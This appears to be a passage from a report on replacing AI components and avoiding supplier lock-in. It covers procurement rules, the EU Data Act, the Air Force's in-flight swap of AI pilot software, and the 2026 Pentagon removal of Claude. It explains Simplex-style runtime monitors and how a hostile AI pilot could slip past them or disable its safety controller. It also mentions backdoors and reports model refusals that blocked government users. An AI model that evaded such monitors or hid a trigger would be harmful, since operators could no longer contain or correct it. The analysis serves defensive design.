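For four modules and a correlation of 0.5, mixing is worth only 1.26 times as much as choosing a whole system. At this correlation the ratio never exceeds √2, about 1.41, however many modules there are. If the correlation is 1, one supplier is best at everything and mixing adds nothing. High correlation may well be a problem for AI systems, because four modules that all run on their supplier's one language model will probably share its strengths and weaknesses.

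Modules can also depend on each other directly, so that the value of the system is no longer the sum of the values of its modules. For example, the office may have adjusted its urgency rating to the style of the old summaries, and a better summariser could then make the ratings worse. With three versions of each of four modules, the buyer can test the 12 modules separately if they are independent, but otherwise it may have to test all 3⁴ = 81 combinations. At $50,000 per combination, that would cost about $4 million, more than the $3.4 million that mixing adds in the example. In the worst case, only modules from the same supplier work together, and the buyer must again choose a whole system.

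A design with fewer boundaries can also perform better, because its designers can adjust every part to every other. According to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), product designers prefer modular structures when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. The option argument omits the performance lost to modularity, so a buyer should subtract it together with the cost of the interfaces.

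### How suppliers respond

A supplier that profits from lock-in has good reason to preserve it. Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors could not sell blades for them, and Kodak tried to stop independent firms from repairing its photocopiers. Klemperer also mentions allegations that IBM and Microsoft deliberately obstructed compatibility with competitors' products.

An AI supplier can accept the standard request format and also add extensions. For example, the office's supplier might offer to store earlier letters on its servers so that the office doesn't have to resend them with each follow-up. This saves money, and the basic interface remains standard. But once the office relies on this storage, a replacement model will receive follow-up letters without the earlier correspondence. The office could avoid this by keeping its own copy of the letters and using only functions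 that several suppliers offer, though it would have to give up some useful ones.

Bundling has a similar effect even when there is no technical obstacle. Suppose a model, a document store and case-management software cost $4 million each, or $10 million together. An office that wants to replace only the model has to buy the other two separately for $8 million. A rival must therefore charge less than $2 million for its model to beat the bundle's price, even if its model is much better. Farrell and Klemperer cite economic models in which such ties shut out companies that sell only one product, which would leave the office with fewer substitutes. Loyalty discounts and frequent-flyer schemes also make it expensive to change supplier.

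Suppliers can also be open at one layer and keep control at another. Gillette and its rivals tried to make blades that fitted each other's razors, while each company's razors accepted only its own blades. An AI supplier could similarly accept prompts and requests in a competitor's format to make switching easy for new customers. If those customers then pay for fine-tuning (further training of the model on their own examples), the supplier may keep the resulting model on its own servers, so they can't take it with them if they leave. Swanson's warning about products with open programming interfaces and proprietary technology underneath applies here too.

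Some companies choose to be replaceable. Buyers may refuse to commit to a new supplier because they fear it will raise prices later. Farrell and Klemperer describe how the supplier can reassure them by licensing a second company to make the same product. Compatibility also tends to suit smaller firms, which have few captive customers to lose. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and favour careful public policy to encourage compatibility.

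Large buyers can use their purchasing to push suppliers towards compatibility with rivals' products, as US federal agencies did with mainframe makers in the late 1970s. But the Greenstein study that Farrell and Klemperer cite for this also found that agencies in the 1970s were likely to buy from the company they already used, even after allowing for other reasons to prefer it.

### The American purchasing memorandum

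The US government is now trying to avoid the same dependence on AI suppliers, a problem that became urgent for the Pentagon in 2026. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House budget office (OMB), tells federal agencies to consider who supplies their AI, whether they can move their data, and whether systems will continue to work together, so that they avoid costly dependence on a single vendor. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* describes requirements for every stage of a purchase, from market research to the end of the contract, including protection against lock-in and terms on intellectual property.

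The memorandum clearly covers AI models, since Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Management and Budget adopted Memorandum* gives its scope as public bodies' purchases of AI systems and services. Agencies have to write clear and specific requirements and buy by performance, which means describing the result they want instead of the method. This should make replacement easier, because an agency that has defined a good result for one supplier can use the same definition to test the next.

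OMB issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025, replacing an earlier one from the Biden administration. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* notes that agencies had 270 days to revise their purchasing procedures, which gave them until late December 2025. In July 2026, the OECD's policy register still listed the memorandum as *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026).

Its main weakness is that it binds the agencies and not the suppliers, so a supplier only has to do what the agency writes into the contract. Defence weapons programmes also had to plan for intellectual property, but of the five that GAO reviewed in 2025, only four had a strategy, and none of the four included everything the rules required. An agency with few specialists may well copy a paragraph about portability into its contract without checking whether it could change supplier.

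The memorandum also directs agencies to maximize their use of American-made AI. This reduces the number of possible substitutes and gives the remaining suppliers less reason to offer good exit terms. Suppliers will also charge more at the start if stronger contract terms cut their future profits from lock-in. In Farrell and Klemperer's simple model, the agency pays the same total with or without those terms, but having them lets it leave for reasons other than price.

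### The European right to leave

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives customers of cloud computing and similar services a legal right to switch provider. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a customer covered by the switching rules can end its contract before any minimum period is over, even if it signed before that date. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* adds that the rules cover providers outside the EU that serve customers in the EU.

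Providers must put the right to switch into their contracts, explain how to move, and cooperate in good faith. Until 12 January 2027 they may charge for the switch, but no more than it costs them. From that date they may not impose any switching charges (Article 29, text on Hannes Snellman's website). Where the Act expects the customer to get an equivalent service from the new provider, the old provider must help with information, documentation, technical support and, where appropriate, tools. It does not have to rebuild the service at the new provider (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

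It is less clear whether the right covers a language model. The Act applies to "data processing services". Under the definition quoted in Mondaq's *Data Act Deep Dive Part 3*, these let customers draw on a common stock of computing power over a network whenever they need it. The resources have to be configurable and able to grow or shrink with demand, and customers can start using them quickly, with little effort from the provider. A model that a supplier runs on its own servers and charges for by the request fits much of this description. The supplier could object that its customers buy written answers and never configure any computing resources. The case for coverage looks stronger for a general cloud platform that also offers models than for a company that sells only answers, but regulators or courts will have to decide. A model that the office runs on its own machines is not a data processing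 service.

Customers may also still have to pay to leave, because the ban on switching charges does not cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. RPC's *The EU Data Act is live* notes that these penalties must be "proportionate", with no further indication of what that means. If a supplier could demand most of the remaining fees, the right to leave would be worth little to a customer in the first year of a three-year contract. But a supplier that gave a discount for a three-year commitment could fairly object to a low penalty, since it would lose the income that was meant to pay for the discount.

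The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would loosen the rules. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that it would exempt custom-made services under contracts from before 12 September 2025, apart from basic computing infrastructure, because renegotiating those contracts could be expensive. Suppliers of the exempted services would still have to phase out switching charges. The exemption could matter for AI because a supplier may have adapted a system to one customer, and such customers often have the highest switching costs.

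The amendments would also expressly allow proportionate penalties in fixed-term contracts. Even with the new exemptions, providers would have to judge what some existing duties require, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. In April 2026, when lawmakers had not yet adopted the package, the digital rights organisation EDRi (2026) opposed it. EDRi argues that the Commission is presenting a shift of power as simplification, and wants any final text to protect user control and fair competition.

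Even a strict version of the Act would remove only part of the switching cost. The Act treats switching largely as extracting data, converting it and uploading it elsewhere. The office could take its letters and prompts with it, but the new supplier's model would be different. Suppose that $0.5 million of the $9 million switching cost in the earlier example is the old supplier's charges. Without those charges, switching would still cost $8.5 million, more than its $8 million benefit. Most of the remaining cost comes from the office's own work of rewriting prompts, testing the new model and getting approval to use it.

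## Exchanging the AI pilot of an uncrewed fighter

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jet fighters, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), to fly alongside its crewed ones. A pilot in a crewed fighter gives a CCA a general instruction, and the CCA's onboard software works out how to follow it. The first two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. According to the Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the service intends to field about 1,000 CCAs and buy more than 150 by the end of the decade.

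The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission software separately, so that it can change one without the other. On 24 February 2026, a YFQ-44A switched from one company's software to another's during a flight. Few public cases come as close to a direct swap of one AI component for another.

### How A-GRA divides the aircraft

The exchange relied on an interface standard called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). It separates flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely, from mission autonomy, which decides what the aircraft does on a mission. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, whose unit is working out how to use CCAs, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. An order to patrol an area would pass through the aircraft roughly like this:

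1. A human gives the order, from a crewed fighter or from the ground.
2. The mission autonomy turns the order into a plan, for example a route and a way of responding to other aircraft.
3. It sends commands across the A-GRA interface to the flight autonomy.
4. The flight autonomy carries out the commands and keeps the aircraft stable.
5. The aircraft's systems send data back, and the mission autonomy adjusts its plan.

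A related standard, the U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026), defines a common set of messages that military systems can use to exchange mission-level commands and reports about the situation. It leaves the choice of hardware and transport open. The messages have a fixed structure, unlike the free text that goes into and out of a language model.

The government owns A-GRA. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed the standard and a kit for companies that write mission autonomy, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy and integrates another company's mission autonomy into the aircraft. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reported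 that the Air Force made the standard public in July 2026.

Government ownership avoids part of the F-35's problem, because no contractor can withhold the interface description. But the Air Force pays licence fees for the mission autonomy, so it probably won't own the AI pilots themselves. It could replace a faulty AI pilot but might still need the supplier to repair it.

Col. Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* that flight autonomy consists of the parts "highly coupled with your flight and safety critical software". These parts depend on the particular aircraft, so moving them to another would mean retesting them. If they stay with the aircraft, the mission autonomy can change more often and with less testing.

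It is not entirely clear how much new software affects airworthiness, the official judgement that an aircraft is safe to fly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of slides, says that A-GRA "minimizes" the effect. The Air Force's July 2026 announcement, *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, says that updates can be made "without impacting airworthiness". The first claim is easier to believe, because a new AI pilot may command combinations of manoeuvres that nobody has tried on that aircraft, and somebody has to check that the flight autonomy can handle them.

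### A simple controller that can take over

The safety idea behind such a split is about thirty years old. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described Simplex, an architecture they had developed so that operators could upgrade control software while a machine was running. Many factories and weapon systems kept outdated software because their operators were afraid to change it. In one factory, researchers had found a better way to run a process, but the technician who wrote the control code had left and the last attempt to modify it had shut the process down, so the line manager refused to install the improvement.

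The standard protection at the time was to run the same software on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues pointed out that this makes upgrades either useless or dangerous. If an operator upgrades one of three computers, the other two outvote it. If the operator upgrades two and the new version has a bug, those two outvote the computer still running the old version.

Simplex instead allows controllers that behave differently, as long as each keeps the machine within set limits. Its complex controller does the job well, but nobody can prove that it is safe. Its safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module normally lets the complex controller run the machine, but switches to the safety controller before the machine reaches a state from which the safety controller could not recover it.

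The decision module needs a rule for when to intervene. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one rule, in which the module calculates whether the machine would stay safe if the complex controller stayed in control for one more control interval and the safety controller then took over. If so, the module allows the command.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of two aircraft in formation that must stay at least 30 metres apart. Checking the present distance is not enough, because an aircraft 31 metres away may be approaching too fast to stay outside that limit. Suppose the second aircraft is 160 metres behind the first and gaining on it at 40 metres per second. The safety controller can reduce this closing speed by 8 metres per second every second, and the decision module checks every half second.

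- If the complex controller wants to hold the speed, the aircraft gets 20 metres closer in the next half second. The safety controller then needs 40² / (2 × 8) = 100 metres to bring the closing speed to zero. That leaves 40 metres between the aircraft, so the module allows the command.
- If the complex controller wants to speed up by 8 metres per second every second, the aircraft gets 21 metres closer and reaches a closing speed of 44 metres per second. The safety controller then needs 44² / (2 × 8) = 121 metres. That would leave only 18 metres, so the module rejects the command and the safety controller takes over.

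This calculation does not depend on how the complex controller chose its command, so the controller could be a neural network, an older program or a human. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers therefore do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the complex controller, which is what an owner who wants to replace it needs. They also warn that this monitoring should add to people's confidence in the complex controller, not substitute for that confidence.

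In May 2016 a similar system saved a student pilot who had passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. His F-16 dived from above 17,000 feet until the collision-avoidance system, which the Air Force had begun installing in 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In a case study in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), checks of this kind prevented collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

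Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes two arrangements in civil aviation. In the first, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. In the second, a flight guidance system too complex for the highest level of safety certification steers an autopilot certified at that level. The CCA looks most like the second, with mission autonomy in place of the guidance system.

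In its announcements, though, the Air Force does not call A-GRA a Simplex design or explain when the flight autonomy may refuse a command. Some of the safeguards may still be in development. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* reports that Merlin Labs is contributing ways for an aircraft to detect faults and recover from failures.

The method also depends on a check that is simpler than the task. Sha illustrates this with a fast sorting program that nobody has verified. A small program can confirm that the sorted list is in order and contains all the original items. If the check fails, a slow but verified program sorts the list again. An aircraft can similarly measure its height and its distance from other aircraft. The complaints office has no comparable way to check for a missing deadline, because finding every deadline in a letter is part of the job it gave the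 model.

### The flights of February 2026

By early 2026 the Air Force had given mission autonomy contracts to five companies and had named two of them, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It paired Collins, which makes the Sidekick program, with General Atomics, and Shield AI, which makes Hivemind, with Anduril.

Sidekick flew first. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* reports that an operator on the ground switched on the autonomy mode and sent commands to a YFQ-42A, which followed them for more than four hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* notes that the company had already shown the aircraft could take off and land at the push of a button, using flight autonomy separate from the mission software.

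The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) quotes Jason Levin, Anduril's head of engineering, as saying that the two companies had worked closely together for "the last several months" to prepare for Hivemind's first flight on the YFQ-44A. Their engineers ran many simulations to connect Hivemind to the flight control software. They used software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real program flies a simulated aircraft, and hardware-in-the-loop tests, which add real aircraft equipment. Anduril's announcement, in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril* (2026), calls integrating another company's software "a significant technical endeavor" and credits A-GRA with making it quick.

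On 24 February the YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and worked through a series of planned tasks. Shield AI (2026) reports that Hivemind also handled mid-flight changes to the mission. Anduril then switched the aircraft to its own program, Lattice, which completed the same test points before the aircraft landed.

The public accounts include no scores, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether Lattice performed the tasks as well as Hivemind. Helfrich said that Sidekick and Hivemind had both "performed as expected". Jensen compared them to student pilots who must first show they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft.

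Other aircraft have made similar exchanges. General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone, switched between Hivemind and a government-owned program. Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft flew a practice patrol and engagement with Hivemind, then switched back to Northrop's own software. So the February flight's success was not luck, and Hivemind has worked on many types of aircraft, including a helicopter.

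There is less evidence that any AI pilot can move between the two CCAs. Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Hivemind had to be able to fly both designs in simulation, but there was not enough time to flight-test it on both. The February tests, in which two programs worked on one aircraft, therefore did not show that either program could fly both CCAs.

### Six suppliers and one winner

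*US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Air Force ordered both aircraft into production in June 2026. The Air Force also signed six-year contracts for mission autonomy with Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It can buy licences from any of these companies at any time during the six years, as long as that company's software still complies with A-GRA.

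Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money to compete in the first of two six-month phases. After the first phase, the Air Force will assess their progress and make another round of awards. It plans to choose a primary supplier for the first batch of CCAs by summer 2027.

The contracts also entitle a supplier to its full licence fee only if its software gives the Air Force a combat capability that fits its operators' needs and feedback. This should help against an AI pilot that does its job badly, but it would do little against a backdoor, because software that behaves perfectly until the trigger appears would still earn the full fee.

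Anduril's place among the three finalists is good evidence that the market is open. In February the Air Force was not considering Lattice for the first batch of aircraft, and Anduril had apparently developed it with its own money. Gen. Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most important programmes, said then that a company that loses a competition can keep developing its product and compete again. Four months later Lattice was back in the competition with government funding. A common interface made this easier by letting Anduril show its software working on a real CCA.

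But Anduril also builds one of the two aircraft, the YFQ-44A, and aircraft makers are responsible for integrating mission autonomy. It may therefore have to make its rivals' software work well on its aircraft while selling competing software. General Atomics is in a similar position. A public standard makes it harder for an aircraft maker to obstruct a competitor, but the maker could still give its own program more engineering time or earlier notice of changes.

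Choosing a primary supplier may also weaken the alternatives. Each new weapon or sensor will require more integration and testing, and the five losing suppliers may have little reason to keep up without paid work. A licence option from 2026 will be worth much less in 2030 if the software it covers has not flown for three years. The Air Force could prevent this by paying at least one other supplier every year to stay current, though it may never need the substitute.

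Testing has moved quickly since the contracts. In July the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center announced a live-fire test, and Edwards Air Force Base reported that Jensen's unit had taken CCAs to an exercise in Nevada. In September *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the aircraft would join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). In November *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind had flown several CCAs together and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. If the first phase of the software competition began with the June awards, it was nearly over by early December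 2026.

These tests make the AI pilots more useful and harder to replace. In February a substitute only had to repeat some basic tasks. A substitute for Hivemind would now have to fly in formation and use the tactics that human pilots have begun to learn. Brig. Gen. David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, expects changes to the mission autonomy to affect how the Air Force trains the crews who fly with it. If he is right, requalification after a change would have to include those crews as well as the software.

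### Hours, weeks or months

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the official description of the standard, says that autonomy software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months". It does not name a test or an aircraft, or explain which work those hours include.

The nearest published figure seems to be from August 2025. Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, quotes Col. John Dayton, an Air Force official responsible for such architectures, on the time needed to replace a human-machine interface, the part through which people see and control what a system does. That time had fallen from four months to under five hours. This is a large improvement, but it happened in a laboratory and involved an interface rather than an AI pilot.

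The companies give longer times. Bradley said that connecting Hivemind to a new type of aircraft takes weeks, and that Shield AI gets faster each time. Anduril and Shield AI had worked together for several months before their first flight.

These figures may all be correct, because they could describe different jobs. Integrating two companies' software for the first time might take months, and connecting an experienced company's software to another type of aircraft might take weeks. Loading a program onto an aircraft that it already fits could well take hours, and switching between two programs already on board is quicker still. An operator that suddenly distrusts its AI pilot may be able to replace it before the aircraft lands if a tested substitute is on board. Otherwise, the aircraft may have to do without mission autonomy for weeks.

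The Air Force could settle the matter by publishing how long a compliant program that has never flown on a particular CCA takes to go from delivery to approval for missions. That time should include all the testing, since the Navy's sonar programme could install new software much faster than it could evaluate it.

### If the outgoing software were hostile

The February exchange was planned, and nobody suspected a fault in either program. Engineers had integrated both before take-off, so the flight mainly tested whether the operator could connect a substitute. It did not test whether anybody would have noticed that Hivemind needed replacing. The only substitute came from a company that was helping to run the test.

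Recognising that the AI pilot needs to be replaced might be the hardest part. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses Simplex to protect drones against attacks as well as faults. Its decision module switches to the safety controller when it detects a violation of the safety limits. But a hostile AI pilot could do a lot of harm without violating any. The flight autonomy would detect only safe manoeuvres if the pilot flew smoothly to the wrong place, failed to report an enemy aircraft or picked the wrong target.

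A hostile program might also attack the software meant to contain it. One of Sha's conditions for a safe design is that the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one. If both run on the same computer, a program that gains control of that computer could disable the safety controller or ignore an instruction to stop.

Sha and colleagues considered faulty and hostile control programs in 1995. In one demonstration, a single personal computer balanced an upright pendulum, and visitors were invited to put any bug they liked into the control program. The bugs could not make the control worse. To handle deliberate attacks, they used three computers that monitored whichever one was in charge and could remove it by majority vote. An attacker with full administrator rights on one of the three still could not degrade the control. It is unclear from public accounts of the February flight whether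 Hivemind and Lattice ran on separate computers, or whether either could have blocked the switch. If one of these programs were hostile, the flight autonomy would have to cut off its commands without its cooperation.

The handover would be different too. Sha and colleagues replaced a component in four stages:

1. The system starts the new component.
2. It feeds the new component current data, and monitors its output without using it.
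3. It waits until that output has settled.
4. It turns off the old component's output and turns on the new one's.

In the second stage, the new component can get information about the current situation from the old component or directly from the sensors. Getting it from the old component is convenient for an ordinary upgrade. If the old component is hostile, however, the new one should not use anything it passes on, such as a list of friendly aircraft. The sensors can supply the aircraft's position and speed, but not which targets a human has approved or which tasks are complete, so the operator would need a separate record of those. This problem apparently did not arise in February, because Lattice repeated the test points and did not have to finish a task that Hivemind had begun.

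The safest response may be for the operator to disconnect the hostile AI pilot in flight and look for a substitute after the aircraft has landed. This requires flight autonomy that can take the aircraft home and land it without any mission autonomy. The Air Force would lose the mission but would have time to test the new software properly.

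## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026, three days after the YFQ-44A switched AI pilots in flight, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The military had six months to phase it out. This is the largest known forced replacement of a language model, and it started just before a war with Iran in which American commanders used Claude to help choose targets.

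### One model on the classified networks

Seven weeks earlier, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025, had issued an AI strategy that required replaceable components. In a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that system architectures "must enable component replacement at commercial velocity". He told programme managers who buy AI to enforce modular open systems. The interfaces had to be documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help, which would avoid the F-35's problem with missing data.

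The memorandum also calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* contrasts this with the 18 months that Microsoft took to bring OpenAI's GPT-4 to its cloud for top-secret work. To save time, Hegseth set up a board that can waive testing and approval rules unless a statute requires them. He wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what people intend.

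In January the department had very little to replace Claude with. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company approved for classified networks, and that until recently Claude was the only language model publicly known to run there. The department got Claude through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic released Claude Gov, a version for national security users, in March 2025 and reached an agreement worth up to $200 million in July.

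Claude's most important use was probably in the Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis and targeting platform that the data company Palantir owns and licenses to the military. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude in Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons.

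Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. So the department knew that an AI company might object to how the military used its product, but it still came to depend on one model.

### The disagreement over terms

The January memorandum also required that, within 180 days, every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic would not accept this requirement. Its terms for the military already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

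The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations. The talks began in autumn 2025 over GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

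Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first would have removed Claude and the second would have kept it.

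Anthropic refused. Trump's order came on the afternoon of the deadline, and about an hour later Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, which would have been by 1 September.

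Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, had been hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. In its public statement, quoted in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), the department cited one principle, that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes without a supplier entering the chain of command.

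Anthropic replied that its two restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. It told the court that it cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the department has it. The claim about an approval role came from a December meeting where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

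The department did not base the removal on a malfunction. The California court found it undisputed that, apart from the argument over restrictions, Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about Claude's performance. The closest thing to a malfunction was a 2025 incident at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A refusal is a failure for the person who needs an answer, but it differs from missing a deadline in a letter because the supplier trained the model to refuse certain requests.

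This case concerns the supplier's control, one of the complaints office's reasons for distrust. Michael's remark about backdoors would have added tampering as another reason, but the government later dropped that part of the argument. It conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The remaining issue was whether the government could trust Anthropic.

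### Two courts, two outcomes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, because the two laws have different routes of appeal. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the orders before her but left the department free to change AI suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not satisfy the law it relied on, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

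Part of her evidence was that the government had kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that the judge cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that was removing Claude, began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute had supported the government in the parallel case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. In March, by contrast, a group of former defence and intelligence officials had told lawmakers that the designation was meant for companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow, and that using it against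 an American firm set a dangerous precedent.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one. Judge Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Henderson dissented.

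The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so it does not require an adversary. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that Claude posed such a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute about the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for Anthropic's views on regulating AI. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"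 and causing operations to fail.

The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's restrictions. Judge Lin described the military usage policy as purely contractual, since Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it or to watch what the department does. The D.C. Circuit stressed what Anthropic trains into the model. Both descriptions can be true, because a supplier with no access to a delivered model may still have shaped what it refuses to do, and those refusals stay in every copy, including one on the buyer's own machines. The department would have to test for them, as it would with any other company's model.

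On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed decisions that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

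For now, the department may exclude Claude from its own information systems and from contractors' work on them. Judge Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors avoid Anthropic altogether. Neither ruling requires the department to resume using Claude. Both Judge Lin and Anthropic acknowledged that the department could have changed suppliers without any designation. But an ordinary change of supplier would have covered only the department's own purchases. Much of the department's use of Claude was through other companies' products, such as Maven, and the designation gave it a way to remove Claude from those too.

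### Finding Claude and finding a substitute

The first condition of replacement is knowing that the component should go, and Hegseth's decision met it without anyone having to detect a fault. Finding out where Claude was used was harder. The department ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. Other agencies also decided to remove Claude before checking where they used it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had announced that it would disable Claude, told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Trade associations told the California court that their members did not know what the rules required when a product contained work done with Anthropic's help.

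Lockheed Martin, which had the easiest position, said it expected minimal impacts because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models for any part of its work. The company made this statement in the first days of the ban, before it had replaced anything, but it is what a buyer with a modular system should be able to say.

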